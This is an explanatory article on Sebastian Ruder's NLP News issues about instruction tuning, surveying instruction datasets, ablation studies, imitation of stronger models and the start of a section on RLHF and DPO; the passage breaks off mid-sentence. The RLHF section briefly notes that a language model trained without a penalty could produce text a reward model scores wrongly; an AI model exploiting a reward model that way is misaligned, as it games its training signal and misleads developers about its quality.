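# Sebastian Ruder's NLP News on instruction tuning and post-training

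## The newsletter issues and how instruction data is made

*NLP News* is research scientist Sebastian Ruder's newsletter about machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. In the autumn of 2023, he devoted two issues to instruction tuning, the step that trains a text predictor to do what a user asks.

Developers need this step because they start from a *base model*, which learns only to predict how a text continues. It picks up a great deal of knowledge that way but handles requests badly. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave plain instructions to GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, and it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and continued past any sensible stopping point. *Post-training* is everything developers do to a base model afterwards. It usually starts with instruction tuning, often followed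 by preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers.

Ruder completed a doctorate in NLP while working at AYLIEN, a text-analytics start-up in Dublin, and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In February 2024 he explained in *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* why he had joined Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, and he went on to lead its multilingual team. He now works for Meta in Berlin on multilingual models and evaluation, according to the *About* page of his website. In *About NLP News*, he describes the newsletter as a selection of research highlights with context and guidance on where the field might go. The two issues on instruction tuning fit that description, since Ruder ran no experiments for them and based his conclusions on the papers he chose.

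*Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* appeared on 4 October 2023 and *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2* on 15 November, according to the *NLP News* archive. Ruder merged the two into a blog post, *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*. Several later issues touch on post-training. He never devoted an issue to preference training, and his views on it appear mainly in a round-up of conference papers from December 2023. In 2024 he wrote about machine translation for languages a model has not seen (February), Cohere's model Command R+ (April) and evaluation (May).

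Ruder announced in Vol. 1 that the next issues would cover newer datasets and instruction-tuned models. Vol. 2 covered the datasets, but the archive has no survey of the models. The closest is the Command R+ issue, which covers a single model. In June 2026, the newest item in the *NLP News* feed was still the evaluation issue of 13 May 2024.

### A definition by data

Ordinary *supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. According to Ruder, instruction tuning differs only in its data, where each example also states the task in words. The following school science question, shortened from Super-Natural Instructions (a dataset described below), shows the difference.

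| | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Which part of a bicycle moves in a circle: (A) the seat, (B) the frame, (C) a pedal or (D) the kickstand? | C |
| Instruction tuning | Find the correct answer to this science question and reply with its letter only. Which part of a bicycle moves in a circle: (A) the seat, (B) the frame, (C) a pedal or (D) the kickstand? | C |

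Both rows have the same target and training procedure. But a model trained only on questions and letters learns one task, while training on many tasks, each with its own statement, encourages a model to use the statement. That is why, as Ruder puts it, instruction-tuned models generalise more easily to new tasks.

In Vol. 1, Ruder sorts instruction data into two categories. Researchers make the first by adding instructions to existing NLP datasets, and the second by showing a model some of the resulting examples and having it generate new ones. In Vol. 2, he adds datasets that fit neither category because people wrote them from scratch or collected them from real chatbot use.

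### Adding instructions to existing datasets

By 2021, NLP researchers had spent decades building datasets for single tasks such as summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. Each record held an input and a correct output and lacked only an instruction, which a template could add to every record at once.

The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, shows the method in its simplest form. It was released with *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the instruction-tuned model T0. A P3 template is text with gaps. Some gaps take a field from the raw record, such as `{Document}`. Others use information stored with the template. For example, `{Choices[label]}` looks up the record's label in a list of answer words, so that a number in the data becomes a word the model can produce.

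Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) print a template in this style in *Unnatural Instructions*. They took some of their templates from PromptSource, the tool for writing P3's prompts, and modelled others on it. The printed template begins "My college roommate asked me what this article means:", leaves a gap for the article, and ends "So I recapped it in layman's terms:". Filling the gap with a news story and using the summary from the original dataset as the target turns the record into an instruction example. A second template makes a second example from the same record.

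Ruder counts 177 English tasks in P3, with about 11 prompts per dataset, and notes that this variety lets researchers study how much a prompt's wording matters. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on a large open multilingual model, adds that P3 leaves out harmful content and programming languages. BLOOM's developers later extended P3 beyond English as xP3.

Natural Instructions reuses the directions that researchers wrote for crowdworkers who were paid to label text for NLP datasets. It puts the directions for 61 English tasks into a common schema, with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. The dataset has 193,000 examples in total. Ruder's reservation is that the outputs are short, which makes the dataset poorly suited to training models for long-form writing.

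Super-Natural Instructions, the successor to Natural Instructions, is much larger. Ruder describes it as "5M examples across 76 tasks in 55 languages", but 76 is the number of task types. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,616 tasks, grouped into 76 types such as classification, extraction and text rewriting. Ruder's other two figures match the paper. The mistake matters because the number of different tasks is the dataset's main selling point. Ruder's figure makes it look barely larger than its predecessor, which has 61 tasks, when it has 26 times as many.

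Eighty-eight contributors, some of them students doing coursework, submitted those tasks through GitHub. They drew on public datasets, intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, and simple invented problems such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One or two reviewers checked each submission, typically over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers also gave feedback on the wording of the English tasks, but the 576 non-English tasks didn't get this extra check because the organisers found it hard to recruit good crowdworkers in other languages.

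Flan 2021, from Google, covers 62 datasets with ten templates each. For classification tasks, it appends a list of the permitted answers, labelled OPTIONS. Without this list, a model might reasonably call a film review "good" when the dataset accepts only "positive". Flan 2022 combines Flan 2021, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds data for dialogue, programming and reasoning. Its nine new reasoning datasets include *chain-of-thought* annotations, which spell out the steps leading to an answer. Some Flan 2022 prompts contain worked examples and others do not, so the model is trained on both kinds.

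What counts as an instruction varies a good deal between these collections. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that instructions average 134 words in Natural Instructions, 57 in Super-Natural Instructions, 25 in PromptSource and 8 in Flan 2021, which is closer to what a person types into a chat window. Honovich and colleagues point out that all such data is limited to tasks that academics had already turned into benchmarks. This *task-derived data* contains very few requests to plan a holiday or soften an angry email.

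### Having a model write the examples

*Synthetic data*, examples written wholly or partly by a language model, could get around that limit without the cost of hiring writers. In Self-Instruct, which set the pattern for this approach, Wang, Kordi and their colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and then ran a loop to generate more.

1. *Write new instructions.* The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from earlier rounds of generation, and prompts the model to continue the list.
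2. *Sort them.* The model decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task, one with a small fixed set of answers. The prompt for this step shows it 12 instructions that do and 19 that do not.
3. *Fill in the example.* For most tasks the model writes an input and then the output. For classification it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input to suit each label.
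4. *Filter.* A new instruction joins the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one, on a measure called ROUGE-L, stays below 0.7. The program also discards instructions that mention images or graphs, duplicate examples, and examples in which one input has conflicting outputs.

Step 3 reverses the order because of a problem with grammar-checking examples. When the model wrote the sentence first, it nearly always wrote a correct one. A dataset made that way would teach a model to answer "no error" every time.

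The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was sound in 54%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9 on unseen tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. An early version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's line of GPT-3 models tuned to follow instructions, scored 40.8. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest that examples with wrong answers in the right format are still useful for training.

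Ruder writes that InstructGPT generated the Self-Instruct data, but plain GPT-3, the base model called "davinci", did. The method is called Self-Instruct because the model learned from its own output, without help from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Self-Instruct also doesn't fit well in Ruder's second category, which covers prompting a model with task-derived data, because the 175 seed tasks were new and their writers did not consult existing datasets.

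Unnatural Instructions fits that category. Honovich and colleagues took 15 examples from Super-Natural Instructions and arranged them in five sets of three. They showed text-davinci-002, a member of the InstructGPT family, one set at a time and had it generate a fourth example. The model generated the instruction, the input and any constraints on the answer with high randomness, to encourage variety, and then the output with no randomness, to favour accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples. Having the model paraphrase the instructions, usually twice each, raised the total to 240,670. In a sample of 200 from the original set, 56.5% were fully correct, close to the Self-Instruct figure despite the stronger model. Another 21.5% had wrong outputs, 17.5% had inputs that did not match the task, and 4.5% had incomprehensible instructions.

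In March 2023, Stanford University released Alpaca, which simplified the Self-Instruct pipeline and used a better generator, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 English examples for less than $500. Self-Instruct had improved a model with its own output, but Stanford used a commercial model's output to train a different model, Meta's LLaMA. Much of the synthetic data that followed was made the same way.

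*WizardLM* (2023) uses a method called Evol-Instruct to make instructions more difficult. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. In each round, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input with data such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same domain. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, because a sudden jump to very hard instructions would hurt the trained model's ability to generalise.

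ChatGPT then answers each new instruction, and a filter rejects the rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, if the answer is only punctuation and function words, or if the rewrite copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. A rejected instruction goes back into the pool unchanged for another try in the next round. The final set has 250,000 instructions. Ruder says the process "is repeated three times", which matches the paper only if the first pass is not counted.

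Each example in the sets so far consists of one request and one answer. *Baize* (2023) extends the approach to conversations, using questions from Quora and Stack Overflow as opening topics and having ChatGPT write both the user's and the assistant's messages. Ruder reports 54,000 dialogues from Quora and 57,000 from Stack Overflow, with 3.4 turns on average, plus 47,000 on medical questions. ChatGPT's simulated users may differ from real ones, who are vague, change their minds and make typing mistakes.

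### Data from people

Databricks, a data-management company, asked its employees to write instructions and answers. The resulting dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, has 15,000 English examples in seven categories, including brainstorming, creative writing and summarising Wikipedia passages. Ruder calls it crucial that people wrote both the instruction and the answer in every example.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a larger volunteer-style project, whose organisers wanted to "democratize research on aligning large language models", meaning research on making models behave as people intend. Contributors played both the user and the assistant, following detailed guidelines for each role. Ruder counts 11,000 conversations and another 52,000 examples that have only a prompt. Contributors also gave about 460,000 ratings of the quality of prompts and replies.

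The ShareGPT conversations combine requests from real users, which Alpaca and Baize lack, with answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT users had posted their chats on sharegpt.com, and the developers of the chatbot Vicuna scraped about 70,000 of them. They converted the web formatting, dropped low-quality samples and cut long conversations into pieces. *WizardLM* rates most ShareGPT instructions as easy or moderate, and this weakness motivated Evol-Instruct.

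The datasets differ in their terms of use almost as much as in their origins. According to Ruder's summary, OpenAI's terms prohibit using data from its models to develop competing models. That restriction is a concern for any dataset generated with an OpenAI model, even if the dataset's makers permit such use.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the examples | Languages | Terms | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
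| Natural Instructions | 193k examples, 61 tasks | Existing datasets | English | Public | *Vol. 1* |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 5M examples, 1,616 tasks | Existing datasets, some invented tasks | 55 | Public | Wang, Mishra and colleagues |
| P3 | 177 tasks, about 11 prompts per dataset | Existing datasets | English | Public | *Vol. 1* |
| Flan 2021 | 62 datasets, 10 templates each | Existing datasets | Mainly English | Public | *Vol. 1* |
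| Flan 2022 | Flan 2021, P3, Super-Natural Instructions and additions | Existing datasets | Ruder gives none | Ruder gives none | *Vol. 1* |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 examples | GPT-3 | English | OpenAI terms | Wang, Kordi and colleagues |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 examples | text-davinci-002 | English | OpenAI terms | Honovich and colleagues |
| Alpaca | 52k examples | text-davinci-003 | English | OpenAI terms | *Vol. 2* |
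| Evol-Instruct | 250k examples | ChatGPT, from Alpaca | English | OpenAI terms | *WizardLM* |
| Baize | 158k dialogues | ChatGPT | English | OpenAI terms | *Vol. 2* |
| ShareGPT | 70k conversations | Users and ChatGPT | English | Users may own the text; OpenAI terms | *Vol. 2* |
| databricks-dolly-15k | 15k examples | Databricks employees | English | Permissive, commercial use allowed | *Vol. 2* |
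| OpenAssistant | 11k conversations | Crowd contributors | 42.8% English, 31.4% Spanish, 25.8% other | Permissive, commercial use allowed | *Vol. 2* |

### Ruder's five checks

Vol. 2's survey begins with five things to check before using a dataset: its source, whether it was filtered for quality, the domains and languages it covers, the number of turns in its dialogues, and its licence terms. Alpaca and OpenAssistant are nearly opposite on these criteria.

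A language model generated the Alpaca dataset, so any model trained on it may inherit the first model's biases and mistakes. People wrote the OpenAssistant dataset, and Ruder considers human-written data better but more expensive.

*Quality filtering.* Ruder warns that most filtering relies on simple heuristics or another model, and the pipelines above support this. The filters in Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions and Evol-Instruct catch duplicates, broken formats and refusals, but none of them tests whether an answer is true. Alpaca, which is based on Self-Instruct, doesn't test this either, although the 58% figure for correct outputs does not apply to it because a stronger model wrote its answers. OpenAssistant includes human ratings, so developers can keep only the conversations that people judged good.

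*Domain and language.* Alpaca is general-purpose and English. OpenAssistant is multilingual, but English and Spanish make up about three quarters of its 11,000 conversations, which leaves fewer than 3,000 for all the other languages combined.

Each example in Alpaca has one request and one answer, so a model can't learn from it how to use what a user said earlier. OpenAssistant consists of multi-turn conversations.

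*Licence.* A company that wants to sell a chatbot risks a dispute with OpenAI if it trains on Alpaca. OpenAssistant's licence allows commercial use.

OpenAssistant comes out ahead on all five items in the checklist, but Alpaca has nearly five times as many examples and cost less than $500. The checklist omits size, which is consistent with Ruder's view, later in Vol. 2, that quality matters more than quantity. It also omits difficulty, which Evol-Instruct's designers thought human-written data lacked.

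## What makes instruction data work

Ruder ended *Instruction Tuning Vol. 1* with four points about assembling task-derived data, and *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2* with four takeaways about quality, imitation, base models and combined datasets. The studies he cites support most of this advice, but often under narrower conditions than his one-line summaries suggest.

### Prompts, tasks and mixtures

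Ruder credits the four points in Vol. 1 jointly to two papers. Both use ablations, which remove or change one part of a training recipe to measure its effect. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) trained Google's 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the Flan 2022 data. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin et al., 2022) trained Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT on a pool of tasks from eight collections. Both found that more tasks help and that the mixture matters, but their findings on few-shot prompts conflict. Only *The Flan Collection* tested inverted tasks.

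The table gives some of the T5 results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks. In each pair, the first score is *zero-shot*, where the prompt has no worked examples, and the second is *few-shot*, where it has several.

| Training recipe | Tasks seen in training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
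| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| Without inverted tasks | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balanced mixing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |

Ruder writes that training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improves performance in both settings. In the T5 experiments, the few-shot gains are large on every benchmark, including nearly 14 points on MMLU. The zero-shot gains are less consistent, and zero-shot scores on BIG-Bench Hard are slightly better without the few-shot prompts. The exact proportion hardly matters, since scores peaked anywhere between 10% and 90% few-shot data.

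Iyer and colleagues got a different result. They tried four ways of adding up to five worked examples to training prompts, and the average few-shot score fell each time, from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0. The models failed to follow the required output format. They seemed to have overfitted to the separator between examples, which was always three line breaks, since changing it at test time removed much of the problem. The team left few-shot training out of its final models. Longpre and colleagues varied the spacing and separators in their templates, which may be why T5 didn't have the problem. Ruder's summary doesn't mention the disagreement.

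*Inverted tasks.* Inverting a question-answering dataset means giving the model the answer and training it to write the question. Adding inverted tasks did not improve T5's results on tasks it had seen in training, but it raised the zero-shot MMLU score by almost 9 points. Iyer and colleagues removed inverted prompts because the prompts made tasks hard to categorize, so this evidence comes from only one of Ruder's two sources.

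*Task diversity.* Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on task sets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection of more than 1,800. As the number of tasks grew, MMLU scores kept rising for every size except the smallest, while scores on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 tasks. Similarly, as OPT's training tasks increased from 16 to 1,024, its scores improved on unseen tasks and stayed flat on familiar ones. But the number of tasks explains little on its own. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of the OPT-IML tasks are also in Flan 2022, yet their 3-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML on MMLU, by 50.3 to 49.1 zero-shot and 52.4 to 47.1 few-shot. They suspect that the templates and prompt formats explain the gap, though the base models also differ.

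Iyer and colleagues concluded that the right mixing weights for instruction datasets depend on what the model is for. If every example had the same chance of selection, 71% of the OPT training data would come from Super-Natural Instructions and only 5% from Flan 2021. In one mixture with 25% Flan data, the zero-shot score on unseen Flan tasks rose from 79.2 to 91.2, but the few-shot score on reasoning tasks fell from 23.4 to 18.4. Small additions can also affect performance. Adding reasoning data, at a few per cent of the mixture, raised the few-shot score on unseen reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6. Adding just 0.5% dialogue data lowered the average zero-shot score from 46.0 to 44.8, because the model became worse at keeping to a prescribed format.

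Ruder is right that the weights need tuning, but neither paper gives a rule for tuning them. Longpre and colleagues narrowed the options by leaving out one source at a time, then relied on "practitioner's intuition". In that experiment, their chosen weights scored less than a point higher than equal weights on MMLU and 1.3 points lower on chain-of-thought tests.

### Quality and quantity

Ruder's best-known takeaway, "Quality > quantity", rests on a single paper, *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. For comparison, they trained the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

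Crowd workers then compared answers to 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca's more often than the reverse, and so did GPT-4 as a judge. The crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

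The comparison with Alpaca can't show that quality was the cause, because the two datasets also differ in source, style, variety and answer length. Smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to showing this. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- *Quality.* Filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point, with 2,000 examples in each set.
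- *Diversity.* Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, beat wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two sites may differ in other ways.
- *Quantity.* Increasing the Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The quality filter required a strong positive vote from the site's users, but it also dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, written in the first person or mentioned other answers. Some of the half-point difference may therefore come from length and a consistent style. The quantity result is also narrower than the slogan, since all the added examples came from one source. It is compatible with Ruder's advice to keep adding tasks, because new tasks add different kinds of examples rather than more of the same kind.

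LIMA's small training set left it with weaknesses. It saw 13 safety examples in training and responded safely to only 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. In test conversations, it failed on 15 of 42 turns, while a version trained with 30 extra dialogues failed on 1 of 46. A gap in a small dataset can therefore cause many failures, but a few added examples can be enough to fix it.

*Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) later challenged how researchers measure data quality. Moon, Seo and Lim trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA and on Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest text, under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. They used GPT-4o to compare the models on three sets of prompts. The paper lists five combinations that favour Alpaca-Longest and two that favour LIMA,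 so a researcher could report either dataset as better by choosing the settings.

Training settings sometimes mattered a lot even when the data stayed the same. On one set of 180 prompts, one LIMA model beat another trained with different settings by 146 to 27, with 7 ties. The best combinations of settings used 15 passes through the data, but seven of the ten earlier studies that Moon and colleagues list for this model and data size used three. Many published rankings of small datasets may therefore compare undertrained models.

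Moon and colleagues claim that arbitrary settings "can make any arbitrary conclusion", which is stronger than their evidence supports. They recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each, and at those settings they consider Alpaca-Longest arguably better than LIMA. Their experiment also doesn't test the effect of quantity, because both sets have 1,000 examples. Their result is awkward for Ruder's slogan because examples picked from a noisy synthetic dataset for length alone can compete with examples that researchers chose and wrote by hand. According to Moon and colleagues, Alpaca-Longest's creators also found that it beat the full Alpaca dataset. So a small set can evidently be enough, but careful human curation may not be the reason.

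Research on reasoning models has given firmer support to the slogan "less is more". In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions with step-by-step solutions by a Google model and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on different sets of these examples. On 500 mathematics problems, it scored 93.0% with the selected 1,000, 92.8% with all 59,000 and 90.6% with a random 1,000. On a harder competition with 30 problems, the full set did slightly better than the selection (53.3% against 50.0%), and the random sample did much worse (36.7%). The Qwen model had already been through instruction tuning, so the 1,000 examples refined an existing assistant. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still presents LIMA under the heading "Less Is More" and credits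 small, varied datasets with better generalisation.

### Imitating a stronger model

Ruder's second takeaway, "Imitation != mastery", is about models trained on ChatGPT's answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues collected such answers from ShareGPT, chat servers and a public comparison corpus. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

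The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched in this way 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Accuracy didn't improve along with style. In one example, a model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

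Their results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, show both the failure and an important exception.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Imitating ChatGPT broadly made the models worse, but imitating it only on the tested skill closed more than half of the larger model's gap. Ruder reports the first result but leaves out the second, which has held up better than the headline finding. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a little fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Training it to repeat facts outside that knowledge may even teach it to guess.

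Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), another of Ruder's sources, disagree in part. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, they also trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations, which raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 and its score on school mathematics problems from 14.5 to 27.0. The MMLU gain may partly reflect the test format. Their MMLU prompts had no worked examples, so the base model had to guess what kind of answer to give, whereas Gudibande and colleagues provided five. This doesn't explain the mathematics gain, because those prompts had eight worked examples. Wang, Ivison and colleagues conclude that imitation can bring significant gains if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

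Ruder himself soon recommended a dataset that relies on imitation. NLP News' *EMNLP 2023 Primer* (2023) described the CoT Collection, which adds 1.84 million chain-of-thought rationales to 1,060 tasks from Flan 2022, as particularly useful for smaller models. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) wrote a few demonstrations for each of 26 groups of tasks and had OpenAI's Codex model generate the rest. They gave Codex the correct answers, so it only had to explain them. The team filtered the results because Codex still explained arithmetic badly, and left out tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the explanations were short and uninformative.

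Training on the collection improved Flan-T5, the T5 model already tuned on Flan 2022, when it reasoned before answering. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 3-billion-parameter version rose from 34.1 to 38.4 and the 11-billion-parameter version from 38.6 to 42.2. The practical benefit is smaller, because Flan-T5 had scored higher answering directly before this training. When each model uses its better mode, the gains are 1.3 points for the smaller version and 1.6 for the larger. Kim and colleagues obscure this in their abstract by reporting a 4.34-point gain for the smaller version in the reasoning mode alone, but a 2.60-point gain for the larger version averaged over both modes.

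By 2025 the same approach was producing much larger gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, most of which included written-out reasoning. For small models, this imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the examples solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the same base model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 47.0%.

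This result shows that a model can copy more than a stronger model's style, contrary to the broad reading of Ruder's takeaway. A written-out solution includes the intermediate steps, so the student model can practise the procedure as well as the tone. But the finding about facts still holds. DeepSeek focused on skills such as mathematics and programming, much as the successful Natural Questions experiment focused on one kind of question. It also started from far stronger base models than the first LLaMA. Its mathematics scores are not evidence that imitation fills gaps in a model's general knowledge.

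### Base models and combined datasets

Ruder relies on Wang, Ivison and colleagues for his last two takeaways, that stronger base models give stronger instruction-tuned models and that combining datasets works best. To compare base models, the researchers trained four of similar size on the same mixture of seven datasets and averaged each model's scores on six tests.

| Base model | Tokens seen by the base model | Average score after tuning |
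|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The best score is more than twice the worst, even though the instruction data was identical. Llama-2 7B slightly outscored the first LLaMA at 13 billion parameters, which averaged 45.2. Strong models also gain less from instruction tuning. It raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters but by 0.5 at 65 billion, where it also lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 3.7 points. Of Ruder's conclusions about data, the importance of the base model has the clearest evidence. Gudibande and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently when they found that larger base models helped far more than extra ChatGPT data.

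The evidence for combining datasets is weaker. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each of 12 datasets and on two mixtures. The larger mixture had the highest average score, 45.2, compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT, the best single dataset, but it came first on only two of the six tests, mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard. It also contained about 490,000 examples, nearly three times as many as ShareGPT, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and size. At 65 billion parameters, its lead over ShareGPT shrank to 0.4 points.

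The individual results support variety more strongly than the average does, because each dataset improved some skills and damaged others. Chain-of-thought data raised the mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0. Super-Natural Instructions cut it to 4.0 and cut BIG-Bench Hard from 39.3 to 4.5, although it improved MMLU. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that training on datasets without written-out reasoning makes models forget how to reason that way. Models trained on task-derived data also did badly on open-ended requests. GPT-4 rated the Super-Natural Instructions model above OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in only 4.2% of comparisons, against 70.5% for the ShareGPT model. The advice in Vol. 1 may not apply to chatbots, because it comes from experiments on task-derived data, scored mostly on benchmarks with short answers.

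### What makes a good example, and what one example does

Ruder ended Vol. 2 by noting that researchers lacked a clear account of what makes a good instruction or instruction-response pair, and that they needed ways to identify how a particular example affects a model's behaviour.

Later research has dealt more with responses than with instructions. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to define the consistent style that Zhou and colleagues had aimed for by hand. They split it into linguistic form, meaning how an answer is worded and laid out, and "instructional surprisal", meaning how predictable its content is from the instruction. They found that among datasets of similar quality, those more consistent in both respects produced better models, and they built a program to select such examples automatically. This fits LIMA's results and suggests that some of what researchers call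 quality is uniformity, though selecting for uniformity doesn't help to find true answers.

Another approach is to select examples by their usefulness for a particular task. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) starts with a few examples of the target task. It computes each training example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters, and keeps the examples that push in nearly the same direction as the target task. In tests on Flan 2022, chain-of-thought data, databricks-dolly-15k and OpenAssistant, training on the best 5% often beat training on everything. This is the kind of principled filter Ruder wanted, but because it needs a target task, it is less helpful for developing a general assistant, whose uses can't all be listed in advance.

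The direct way to measure one example's effect is to train the model again without it, which costs far too much to repeat for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model. If *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, then giving a training example *z* slightly more weight changes the loss on a test answer *t* in proportion to

−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

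The two ∇ terms are the gradients for the test answer and the training example, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A negative result means the example made the answer more likely. *H* is too large to compute exactly for a language model, but in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

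They had published that work three months before Ruder asked his question, but they studied the text that base models learn from, not instruction data. They found that the influence on an answer was usually spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. If the same is true of instruction data, developers can use these methods to find groups of examples that encourage a behaviour, but will rarely be able to trace it to a single example.

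## Preference training and the problem of judging answers

Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better, which is often easier for people to give than the good answer to every prompt that instruction tuning needs. Ruder wrote about preference training on 1 December 2023 in the *NeurIPS 2023 Primer*, a round-up of 20 papers from a large AI conference, three of them on learning from human feedback. The most influential of the three, on *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), offered a simpler alternative to the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

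### From RLHF to DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF in three steps.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Developers train a base model on good answers.
2. *Reward modelling.* The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers and people pick the better one in each pair. Developers use this *preference data* to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.
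3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model could produce text that the reward model scores wrongly, or repeat a single high-scoring answer. Step 3 also takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, since developers have to run several models at once and generate new text throughout training.

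DPO skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Researchers already knew that the ideal model from step 3 multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues worked backwards from this to show that any model implies a reward, which depends on how much more likely the model makes an answer than the starting model did. The implied reward also contains a term that is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But that term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other.

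What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from preference data. For one comparison it is

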